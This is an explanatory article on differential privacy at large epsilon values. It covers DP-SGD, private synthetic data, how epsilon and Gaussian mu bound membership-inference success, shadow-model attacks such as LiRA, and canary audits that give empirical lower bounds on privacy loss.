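# Measuring Privacy Empirically in Differentially Private Models with Large Epsilon

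## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. It limits how far the result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. The result may be a table of statistics, a trained machine-learning model, or a synthetic dataset, whose artificial records imitate the patterns in a real dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for its 2020 census releases.

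Older forms of protection had failed in practice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, explains that deleting names from a dataset does not protect people if somebody can link the remaining columns to another source, and that a generative model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. A differentially private algorithm adds random noise as it computes, and a proof bounds how much any single record can influence the output. This bound holds against every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

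### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which means that they are identical except that one of them contains one more record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small slack, where epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much the record can lower a probability too. A larger epsilon means a weaker guarantee.

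Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and some outcome harmful to one patient would have a 1% chance if that patient's record were left out. If the record is included, and ignoring delta, the chance is at most 1.1% at epsilon 0.1, 2.7% at epsilon 1, and 20% at epsilon 3. At epsilon 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times the original 1%, which is more than 100% and so rules nothing out.

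Delta (δ) covers rare failures of the epsilon limit. Practitioners usually set it below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as an example, or about 0.000003 for 100,000 people. The usual ceiling is 1/n because an algorithm that picked one of the n records at random and printed it in full would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/n.

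The guarantee is a property of the algorithm, not of any particular output. It holds for every dataset, even against an attacker who has all the other records, a great deal of computing power and outside data to link with. Later computation on the output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the original data again. This property, called post-processing, lets the owner of a privately trained generator draw any amount of synthetic data from it without increasing epsilon.

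### Neighbouring datasets and the privacy unit

Some researchers define neighbours by adding or removing one record, and others by replacing one record with another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same epsilon. Two models that both have a reported epsilon of 4 may therefore not offer the same protection.

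A larger difference comes from what counts as a record, which is the privacy unit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *unit of privacy* as the choice of definition for neighbouring datasets. This choice determines whom or what the proof protects. If the unit is one transaction or one row, the guarantee is what NIST calls *event-level privacy*. If the unit is everything one person contributed, it is user-level privacy. Suppose a bank trains a chat assistant on its customers' conversations, and one customer's account number appears in thirty of them. A guarantee for each conversation limits what any one of the thirty can reveal, but the model can still learn the number from all thirty together.

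Companies do use the weaker units. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook released a large dataset about web links with protection that covered single actions, not whole users.

The guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. In the simplest case, epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records, so an epsilon of 1 for each conversation becomes 30 for the bank customer. The same arithmetic applies to a secret that several people share, such as a relative's illness that five family members discuss in separate accounts. The problem is often milder in tables, since each person usually fills one row. Even there, Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to describe the protection as covering a user ID, because some people hold two accounts and others share one.

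### Training a model with DP-SGD

Models are ordinarily trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats one small operation many times. The program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It then moves the parameters a little in that direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) turned SGD into DP-SGD, which is still the standard way to train a model privately. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

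1. The program samples a batch by including each training example independently, with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips it: if the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone.
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
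4. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and updates the parameters with the result.

The proof depends on clipping, because without it a single example could have a gradient of any size. Suppose C is 1 and sigma is 4. Clipping scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1, and no example can shift the sum by more than 1, while the noise in each coordinate is typically about 4. But if 1,000 examples in a batch have gradients pointing in the same direction, their sum can approach 1,000, and the noise barely changes it. The model therefore learns what many examples have in common and little that is specific to one.

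Each step spends some epsilon, and training takes thousands of steps. The simplest rule adds up the cost of every step. That rule is correct but very pessimistic, because the noise is fresh each time and the leaks from different steps seldom all line up. The random batches help as well, since an example usually sits out any given step. Abadi and colleagues took account of both, and in their analysis the total for T steps grows roughly as

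ε ≈ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

where c is a constant. Four times as many steps double epsilon, and twice the noise halves it. They give a worked case with 1% sampling, a sigma of 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001. Their method puts the total epsilon at about 1.26. The best earlier method put it at 9.34 for exactly the same training run. The noise and the model are the same in both calculations, and only the proof is better.

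The calculated epsilon holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. Most training code shuffles the data and cycles through batches of fixed size instead of sampling each example independently. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work in which the actual epsilon was up to four times the calculated one for this reason.

### Building a synthetic table from noisy counts

For tables of personal records, methods based on marginals do better than training a neural network with DP-SGD in most comparisons. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns at a time. A marginal for sex and employment, for example, has one cell for employed women, another for employed men, and so on. Each person falls into exactly one cell, so adding or removing a person changes one count by one, however many columns the marginal covers. Protecting the whole marginal therefore uses no more of the privacy budget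 than protecting a single count.

A differentially private program cannot measure everything. In 2018 NIST ran a competition for private synthetic data with records from the 1940 US census. The table had 98 columns, which allow about 5 × 10^205 different rows, so a full table of counts was impractical. *Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes the winning entry and MST, a more general version of it. In the paper's small example, the user selects two marginals, sex by labour-force status and labour-force status by schooling. The program adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 50 to every cell, which hardly matters to a count of 40,000 but overwhelms a count of 3. A fitting routine, Private-PGM, then searches for a probability distribution over complete rows that agrees with the noisy counts as closely as possible, and the program generates synthetic records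 from that distribution.

This example includes no measurement of sex against schooling, so the synthetic table links the two only through labour-force status. If men and women with the same status differ in their schooling, the synthetic records lose that difference. The choice of marginals therefore largely determines how useful the data will be. MST uses part of its privacy budget to find which pairs of columns depend on each other most, and measures a set of pairs that connects all the columns in a tree.

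*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) replaced that single choice with a loop. AIM starts with noisy counts of single columns and fits a first model. In each round it looks for a marginal that the current model gets badly wrong, giving extra weight to those that matter for the statistics the user wants to preserve. It picks one partly at random, because the choice depends on the real data and could leak information about it. It then measures that marginal with noise, refits the model and repeats until the budget is gone. If a round brings little improvement, AIM uses more of the budget on the next one, so with a large epsilon it can measure bigger marginals accurately. Only choosing and measuring use up budget, because fitting the model and generating records are post-processing. In the paper's tests, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than that of the next best method. It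 remains a common choice. For example, *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic car telemetry, uses AIM because it came first in a benchmark of such methods.

### What attackers try to learn

Attacks on a released model or table differ mainly in what the attacker knows at the start and what is still missing.

In membership inference, the attacker has all or most of a record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that a clinic trains on patients with an infectious disease. An attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour had the disease.

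In attribute inference, an attacker uses the known part of a person's record to predict an unknown part. For example, an employer who knows an employee's age, sex and postcode could look for similar people in a published synthetic table and predict the employee's income or diagnosis. Known facts like these are called quasi-identifiers, and an outsider can plausibly get them from public registers or social media.

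Reconstruction recovers all or most of the content of a training record. For example, someone types the start of a sentence about a named customer's credit card into a language model, and the model completes it with the real number. Usage varies, and Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) treat reconstruction and attribute inference as the same problem when the attacker holds a synthetic table.

Differential privacy bears most directly on membership inference, since its definition compares what happens with and without a given record. It also limits reconstruction, because an attacker who can extract a record from a model has shown that the record was in the training data. It does not rule out attribute inference. If income follows closely from age and postcode, an attacker can predict a person's income from a synthetic table even if that person never contributed to it. The definition allows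 this, and *Synthetic Data* (2022) reports that many privacy researchers therefore no longer count attribute inference as a violation, though the person whose income or diagnosis is guessed may disagree. A successful guess is evidence of a leak from someone's own record only if the attacker does better on people in the data than on similar people outside it.

Two rates describe how well a membership attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. If an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and labels 50 of the members and 10 of the non-members as members, the TPR is 5% and the FPR is 1%. The attacker is right in only 52% of all 2,000 decisions, barely better than random guessing, yet 50 of the 60 people it labels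 as members really are members. Because average accuracy can obscure this kind of success, researchers now prefer to report the TPR at a low FPR.

### A limit proved from above and a limit measured from below

The definition turns directly into a limit on these rates. If S is the set of all outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member", then

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With an epsilon of 1 and an FPR of 1%, no attacker can exceed a TPR of about 2.7%. The attacker in the example reached 5%, so the model's epsilon must be higher than 1. Solving for epsilon gives at least ln(5), or about 1.6, before allowing for sampling error. If the model's developers have proved that epsilon is at most 8, the true value lies between 1.6 and 8. If the attack had implied an epsilon above 8, the proof, the code or the experiment would have to contain a mistake.

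An attack can only give a lower bound on the true epsilon. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) defines the true epsilon through the largest ratio of probabilities that any pair of neighbouring datasets and any outcome can produce. An attacker tries one pair and one way of guessing, so the resulting ratio cannot exceed that maximum. A better attack may raise the lower bound, and a better proof may reduce the upper bound, without changing the model.

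The gap between proved and measured epsilon can be very wide. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, trained a simple classifier on shopping records with DP-SGD. Adding up the privacy loss of every step gave a proved epsilon of 8,421, and a modern analysis of the same model gave 10. Their attack found 7.8% of members at an FPR of 5%, and they calculated a lower bound of 0.04 from the difference between these two rates. Using the ratio of the rates in the inequality above raises the bound to about 0.44. The true value is unknown, but it lies between the 0.44 from this one simple attack and the 10 that holds against every attacker.

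## At what epsilon does the promise stop being informative?

The shopping-records classifier at the end of the previous section has a proved epsilon of 10. The proof is correct, but a person whose record was used to train the model will want to know which attacks it rules out. The definition of differential privacy limits an attacker's odds, accuracy and true positive rate, and all of these limits loosen exponentially as epsilon grows.

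### What a given epsilon allows

Suppose an attacker already suspects that a person's record is in the training data, and then obtains the model. By Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the old odds by a ratio: the probability of getting this model with the record included, divided by the probability of getting it without. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, leaving delta aside, so

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε · odds before

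Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, gives the example of a 10% suspicion at an epsilon of 7. That suspicion equals odds of 1 to 9. Since e^7 is about 1,097, the odds can rise to 1,097 to 9, or about 122 to 1, which is a certainty of 99.2%.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a formula that covers other guesses too, such as a diagnosis or a password. If the attacker would succeed with probability p without the release, the chance of success with it is at most

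e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

When p is 50%, this becomes 1/(1 + e^−ε), the upper limit on balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers when half of the tested records are members.

Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, reach the same ceiling from the error rates. Write FNR for the false negative rate, the share of members that the attacker misses. The definition requires both of these:

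FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, every attack satisfies both e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ. The first is the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ from the previous section, since TPR is 1 − FNR. Adding the two and dividing by 2(1 + e^ε) shows that the attacker's average error, (FPR + FNR)/2, is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

The table gives the limits at five values of epsilon. Delta is 0.00001 in the last column, and the other columns leave it out.

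| Epsilon | Factor on the odds | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Ceiling on balanced accuracy | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 85.8% | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Most of the guaranteed protection disappears between an epsilon of 1 and 8, sooner by some measures than by others. At an epsilon of 4, the guarantee allows an attacker to be right 98% of the time on average, but an attacker who wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members as members can still identify at most 5.5% of the actual members. At 8, the guarantee no longer limits how many members that attacker can identify, because e^8 times 0.1% is more than 100%. The limit applies only if the attacker wrongly flags fewer than about one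 non-member in 3,000.

In *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, Bernau, Eibl and colleagues (2021) recommend stating the guarantee as a limit on the attacker's belief, because privacy regulations concern whether somebody can identify an individual, which epsilon measures only indirectly.

### Why one pair of numbers can make a model look worse than it is

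The ceilings in the table are exact for some algorithms. In randomised response, a survey method from 1965, each person gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the false answer otherwise. An attacker who takes every answer as true will be correct exactly as often as the ceiling allows. DP-SGD instead adds normally distributed noise, for which the table overstates how often an attacker can be correct.

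The simplest such algorithm is the Gaussian mechanism, which computes a number and adds normal noise to it. Suppose one record can move the number by at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. An attacker who knows all the other records sees one draw from one of two bell curves, whose centres lie 1/0.6, or about 1.67, standard deviations apart. That distance is mu (μ), the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the formula that links it to epsilon and delta:

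δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With an epsilon of 8 and a mu of 1.67, the two terms are about 0.000038 and 0.000028, and their difference is about 0.00001. This agrees with the conversion table for common pairs in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025).

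The attacker's best strategy for balanced accuracy is to pick the nearer centre. The midpoint lies 0.835 standard deviations from each, so the guess is right with probability Φ(0.835), or 79.8%. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the attacker must answer "member" only when the draw lies at least 3.09 standard deviations above the non-member centre. That threshold is 1.42 above the member centre, and a member's draw exceeds it 7.8% of the time. In general,

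highest TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Plotting this for every FPR gives the trade-off curve. For Gaussian mechanisms at a delta of 0.00001, the five values of epsilon come out as follows.

| Epsilon | Mu | Ceiling on balanced accuracy | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 68% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 7.8% |
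| 20 | 3.45 | 96% | 64% |

The two tables differ because an algorithm satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, and the first table uses only one of them. The mechanism with a mu of 1.67 satisfies (8, 0.00001), but it also satisfies (4, 0.026). At an FPR of 0.1%, the second pair gives an upper bound on the TPR of 0.055 + 0.026, or about 8%. The first pair alone gives an upper bound of 99.97%.

The improvement is smaller for an attacker who tolerates very few false positives. At an FPR of one in 100,000, a mu of 1.67 lets the attacker flag members about 470 times as often as non-members. An algorithm with a delta of zero would need an epsilon of about 6.2 to allow the same ratio. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker finds 7.8% of members. Those members are not well hidden, because in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, nearly 99% of the accusations would be correct.

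DP-SGD has a somewhat different curve from the plain Gaussian mechanism because each step uses a random sample of the data. Gomez and colleagues calculated the curve for an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and published with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001. It almost exactly matches the curve of a Gaussian mechanism with a mu of 1.57. An attacker with an FPR of 10% can reach a TPR of at most 61%, while the published epsilon and delta alone would allow more than 99.9%. A mu of 1.57 also implies an epsilon of about 7.5 at that delta, so the published 8 was a little too high.

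### Publishing mu or the whole curve

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report mu instead of epsilon at a fixed delta. They object that reporting epsilon this way exaggerates the risk, and that epsilon values are comparable only at the same delta, which developers usually set from the size of the dataset. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ has a mu of 1.26. One with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a mu of 1.31, so it is less private despite its smaller epsilon.

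Their procedure starts with a numerical accountant, a program that computes the exact trade-off curve of a training run. A second calculation finds the smallest mu whose curve gives the attacker at least as high a TPR at every FPR, so the reported value never understates the risk. The developer can then measure the distance between the two curves. If it is below 0.01, mu overstates the attacker's maximum advantage (TPR minus FPR) by at most two percentage points. DP-SGD runs with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps pass this test. The mu curve also limits other attacks. If an attacker could guess somebody's hidden attribute 1% of the time without the model, the highest success rate possible with it is the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which is about 26% at a mu of 1.67.

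The proposal does not suit every algorithm. A proof that gives only one (epsilon, delta) pair with delta above zero does not imply any finite mu. No exact curve is known for the general family of methods that pick the best-scoring option with some randomness, which includes the exponential mechanism AIM uses to choose its marginals. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues want developers to publish the tightest description they have, such as the whole curve, alongside the usual pair.

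Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues for keeping the pair as the common format. Cyffers recommends that developers do their accounting with the sharper tools and convert the result at the end, and argues that a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of epsilon matters. That is reasonable for telling 1 from 100, but less helpful around 8, where the first table gives an attacker near-certainty and the second gives 80%.

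Readers used to epsilon also need a sense of what a good mu is. Kulynych and Honkela looked for the mu that allows the same attack success as a given epsilon with a delta of zero. For an epsilon of 1, mu is 0.40 if the attacker's FPR is 1%, and 0.23 if it is one in 100,000. They recommend dividing epsilon by 5 to get mu as a cautious rule, or by 3 where rare events do not matter.

### Better accounting and smaller units

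A developer who gets a large epsilon can do two things before running any attack. The first is to redo the calculation. Ted imagines a model that predicts the length of hospital stays, with an epsilon of 42 that better accounting reduces to 21. The model stays the same, as it did for the shopping-records classifier. In practice, several epsilons on Ted's list of real deployments fell when he adopted a tighter conversion formula.

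Better accounting may not lower epsilon much further. Gomez and colleagues point out that the bounds from modern accountants are already close to the privacy loss measured in experiments where the attacker may choose the entire training dataset. Larger reductions would require assuming a weaker attacker, for instance one who sees the finished model but none of the intermediate ones. Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which that restriction strengthens the guarantee considerably in some settings. Improvements that come from better accounting can also be mistaken for improvements in the training method. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks researchers to name the accounting method with every result.

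The other option is to calculate the guarantee for a smaller privacy unit. In Ted's example, the model protects everything about one person with an epsilon of 21, a single hospital visit with an epsilon of 7, and a single diagnosis with an epsilon of 2. Three quarters of the patients have only one visit, so the relevant epsilon for them is 7. Facebook analysed its web-links dataset this way, first for each type of action and then for each user, and the US Census Bureau calculated the privacy loss for each demographic attribute as well as for each person.

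These extra figures are useful only alongside the figure for the whole person, which they do not change. Cyffers warns that researchers under pressure to report a small epsilon may do so by narrowing what it covers. One common way is to protect only the labels in the training data, on the assumption that everything else about a person is public. But if the model is accurate, those other attributes predict the label, so they are sensitive too. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) does the reverse, protecting the images but not their labels. It reports 82.96% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. DP-SGD, which protects both, reaches 56.4% there. Some of that difference may come from a better algorithm, but the two epsilons do not cover the same data.

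### Why developers accept large values

Accuracy is the main reason for choosing a large epsilon. In 2022 a team led by Soham De set the benchmark for training on CIFAR-10 from scratch with DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues reproduce its accuracy figures, which are 56.8% at an epsilon of 1, 65.9% at 2, 73.5% at 4 and 81.4% at 8. Modi and colleagues put the best accuracy without privacy above 99%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the 2022 result was 32.4% at an epsilon of 8. Cyffers gives a more recent figure of 39.2% at the same epsilon, compared with about 90% without privacy.

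A developer who can train on public images first, and use the private ones only for the final stage, avoids much of the loss in accuracy. De's team reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 after pre-training on ImageNet, and only two points more at an epsilon of 8. Critics object that the public and private images in this experiment are very similar, which a hospital could not count on.

Mokhtari and colleagues tested that concern on medical images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs from diabetic patients, their strongest model, pre-trained on ImageNet, scored 69.3% at an epsilon of 1, 79.2% at 3 and 80.8% at 8. Without privacy, the same model scored 83.6%, and the best published non-private result is 95.1%. The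 techniques that had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on these images.

In this case, raising epsilon from 1 to 3 adds ten points, and raising it from 3 to 8 adds less than two. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, one of the paper's models trained without public data improved even less, from 78.2% at an epsilon of 1 to 79.7% at 8. A developer who chooses 8 because other papers do may be giving up protection for almost no improvement in performance. The paper's definition of privacy also protects only one entry of the dataset, and CheXpert has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, so the guarantee for a patient with several X-rays is weaker than the reported epsilon suggests.

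### What counts as small

Researchers do not agree on a threshold. The most widely used scheme comes from Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, an earlier guide than the one on synthetic data. It assumes that the guarantee covers a whole user and sorts models into tiers:

- An epsilon of 1 or less gives strong formal protection, though often at a large cost in accuracy.
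- An epsilon of up to 10 gives reasonable protection for many applications.
- Above 10, formal protection is weak or absent, and the guarantee alone is not enough evidence that the data are anonymous.

The guide uses 10 because developers were already aiming for it and because complex models become accurate enough to use at roughly that value. It also notes that at this value a single record may make an outcome up to 22,026 times more likely, and expresses the hope that better accounting would show the true protection to be stronger. In the 2025 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues kept the tiers and called a guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own.

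Others draw the line lower. Liu and colleagues consider the theoretical protection weak above 1 and useless above 5. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, call it "essentially vacuous" from 7 upwards, where the accuracy ceiling is at least 99.9%. Both groups reason from the single-pair ceilings in the first table. On the Gaussian curve, an epsilon of 10 at a delta of 0.00001 corresponds to a mu of 2, which limits balanced accuracy to 84% and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to about 14%. That is a real limit, but few people whose records were among that 14% would find it reassuring.

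Cyffers doubts that any fixed threshold makes sense, because the meaning of epsilon depends on how many outcomes are possible. Randomised response with two answers and an epsilon of about 1.1 returns the truth 75% of the time. If people choose among 3,790 emoji, the same epsilon returns a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time, and returning the right one 75% of the time takes an epsilon of about 9.3. An epsilon that does little to hide a yes-or-no fact can therefore still hide a detailed one. Membership in the training data is a yes-or-no fact, so the example does not justify a large epsilon where membership itself is sensitive.

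### Where the whole curve is empty

Reporting mu keeps the guarantee informative at larger epsilons, but the guarantee still becomes empty eventually. At a mu of about 6.2, the curve allows an attacker to identify 99.9% of members while misclassifying 0.1% of non-members. For a Gaussian mechanism with a delta of 0.00001, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 45. At an epsilon of 92, mu is 10 and the two bell curves barely overlap. At this level, neither tighter reporting nor reinterpreting the same proof can give a useful limit on membership inference.

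Swanberg and colleagues cite DP-SGD experiments far beyond this point, with epsilons between 100 and one billion, in which the best reconstruction attacks of the time failed. In one of them, according to *How to DP-fy ML*, a language model memorised significantly less of its training data even at an epsilon of one billion. The proof does not explain these results, because at such epsilons it does not rule out successful attacks. The guide therefore advises developers of models with an epsilon above 10 to gather other evidence before release, by auditing the model, attacking it, or removing sensitive data from the training set.

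## How is an attack turned into a measure of privacy loss?

A developer who needs evidence beyond the privacy proof has two main options. In a shadow-model test, the developer acts as the attacker, training substitute models and using them to judge which real records were in the training data. This gives a pair of rates, such as a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a canary audit, the developer adds artificial records to the training data and checks how reliably an attack detects them, which gives a lower bound on epsilon.

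### Membership tests with shadow models

The simplest membership attack uses the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one example. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses that examples with a low loss were members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 25,000 images as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found no members. Many images are easy, and a model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them, so the attack mislabels easy non-members as members.

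Average accuracy made a useless attack look effective here, but it can also make a dangerous one look weak, as in the earlier example of an attack with 52% accuracy whose accusations were mostly correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, along with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), allows for how easy each record is. It works as follows.

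1. The attacker gathers data that resemble the training data and trains many models of the same kind on random halves of them. About half of these shadow models have the target record in their training data.
2. The attacker gives the target record to every shadow model and notes the model's confidence p in the correct label. The transformation log(p/(1 − p)) turns these confidences into scores that roughly follow a normal distribution.
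3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker gives the record to the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at the resulting score. If the "in" curve is higher by more than a chosen factor, the attacker labels the record a member.

Suppose shadow models that never saw a record score 1 on average (73% confidence), and those that trained on it score 4 (98%). Each group's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model scores 3.5, the curve for models that trained on the record is about 20 times as high there as the other curve, which is good evidence that the real model trained on it too. For an easy record, both curves might be centred on 6, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn almost nothing, however low the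 loss.

To measure the attack, the developer repeats it on many records whose membership is known, raises the threshold until only 0.1% of the non-members pass (a false positive rate, or FPR, of 0.1%), and counts the members that still do. At low FPRs, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely regard it as the best attack at very low FPRs for an attacker who can only query the model. The same paper found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, which a developer can monitor during training without running any attack.

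LiRA's main drawback is that each shadow model takes about as much computation to train as the original. With eight shadow models, the attacker has only about four scores for each bell curve, too few to estimate its width. LiRA's published code therefore uses one width for all records when there are fewer than 64 shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, an attack designed for use with few shadow models, which does not estimate a separate curve for each record. In one common setting, RMIA is equivalent to dividing the real model's confidence in the correct label by the average confidence of the shadow models.

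Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, showed that RMIA and LiRA are the two ends of a family of attacks that differ in how many quantities the attacker estimates for each record. Brännvall compared them on 12 combinations of dataset and model, with between 4 and 254 shadow models. At low FPRs, the attacks that estimate fewer quantities did better with 8 shadow models and those that estimate more did better with 254, with the order reversing somewhere between 32 and 64. LiRA switches abruptly from the typical width across all records to each record's own width, whereas Brännvall's own attack, BaVarIA, moves gradually from one to the other as the number of shadow models grows. On average, one version of BaVarIA matched or beat LiRA with 16 or more shadow models. BaVarIA helped most in the offline setting, where none of the shadow models has trained on the target, and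 beat LiRA there on 10 of the 12 combinations.

An auditor could put the rates from such a test into the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ and solve for epsilon. This would usually give a weak lower bound, because the rates are averages over ordinary records, while epsilon covers the most exposed record anybody could add. To get a strong bound, the auditor has to choose the records deliberately.

### How a canary audit works

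A canary is an artificial record that the auditor designs to be easy to detect. For an image classifier, it might be a photograph with a deliberately wrong label, which the model can predict only by memorising the example. The audit has six steps.

1. The auditor creates a set of canaries.
2. The auditor flips a coin for each canary, adding it to the training data on heads and withholding it on tails.
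3. The auditor trains the model in the usual way.
4. The auditor scores every canary, for example by how much the model's loss on it fell between the start and the end of training.
5. The auditor labels every canary above a threshold as "inserted". The share of inserted canaries above the threshold is the TPR, and the share of withheld canaries above it is the FPR.
6. The auditor allows for sampling error in both rates and converts them into an empirical epsilon.

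The withheld canaries show what scores to expect when the model has not been trained on a canary. A coin flip decides which canaries are included in training, so the two groups do not differ systematically in any other way.

The usual correction for sampling error is the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Its upper bound on the FPR is the highest rate at which so few false positives would still occur 5% of the time. The auditor takes the upper bound for the FPR and the lower bound for the TPR, so that both corrections reduce the result:

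empirical ε = ln((TPR_lower − δ) / FPR_upper)

Suppose the auditor inserts 1,000 canaries, withholds 1,000 and uses a delta of 0.00001. The attack flags 256 inserted canaries and 10 withheld ones. The raw rates are 25.6% and 1%, which would give an epsilon of ln(25.6), or 3.2. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the first rate is 23.3% and the upper bound on the second is 1.69%, so the empirical epsilon is ln(13.8), or about 2.6.

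An auditor can also calculate privacy loss from the attack's success at recognising withheld canaries, and report whichever result is higher. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) do this in *Canaries in the Bank* when auditing a method for generating private synthetic text. They choose the threshold on one set of trials and count the results on another, because reporting the best of many thresholds can give a high value by luck. For the same reason, they divide the permitted 5% error among five canaries, and each canary's share among four bounds, so each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. This requires many more trials, so they run a million with each canary and a million without it.

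### The most that a given number of canaries can certify

The sample size limits the result even if the attack makes no mistakes. Suppose the attack flags all 1,000 inserted canaries and none of the 1,000 withheld ones. The FPR could still be as high as 0.299%, because an attack with that rate would produce no false positives in 1,000 attempts 5% of the time. The lower bound on the TPR is 99.7%. The empirical epsilon is therefore

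ln((0.99701 − 0.00001) / 0.00299) ≈ 5.8

No attack can do better with these canaries, whether the true epsilon is 8, 200 or infinite. A single false positive reduces the result to about 5.35. Each bound here holds with 95% confidence, which guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold. Raising each to 97.5% would give 95% confidence in both, but it would lower the ceiling to 5.6.

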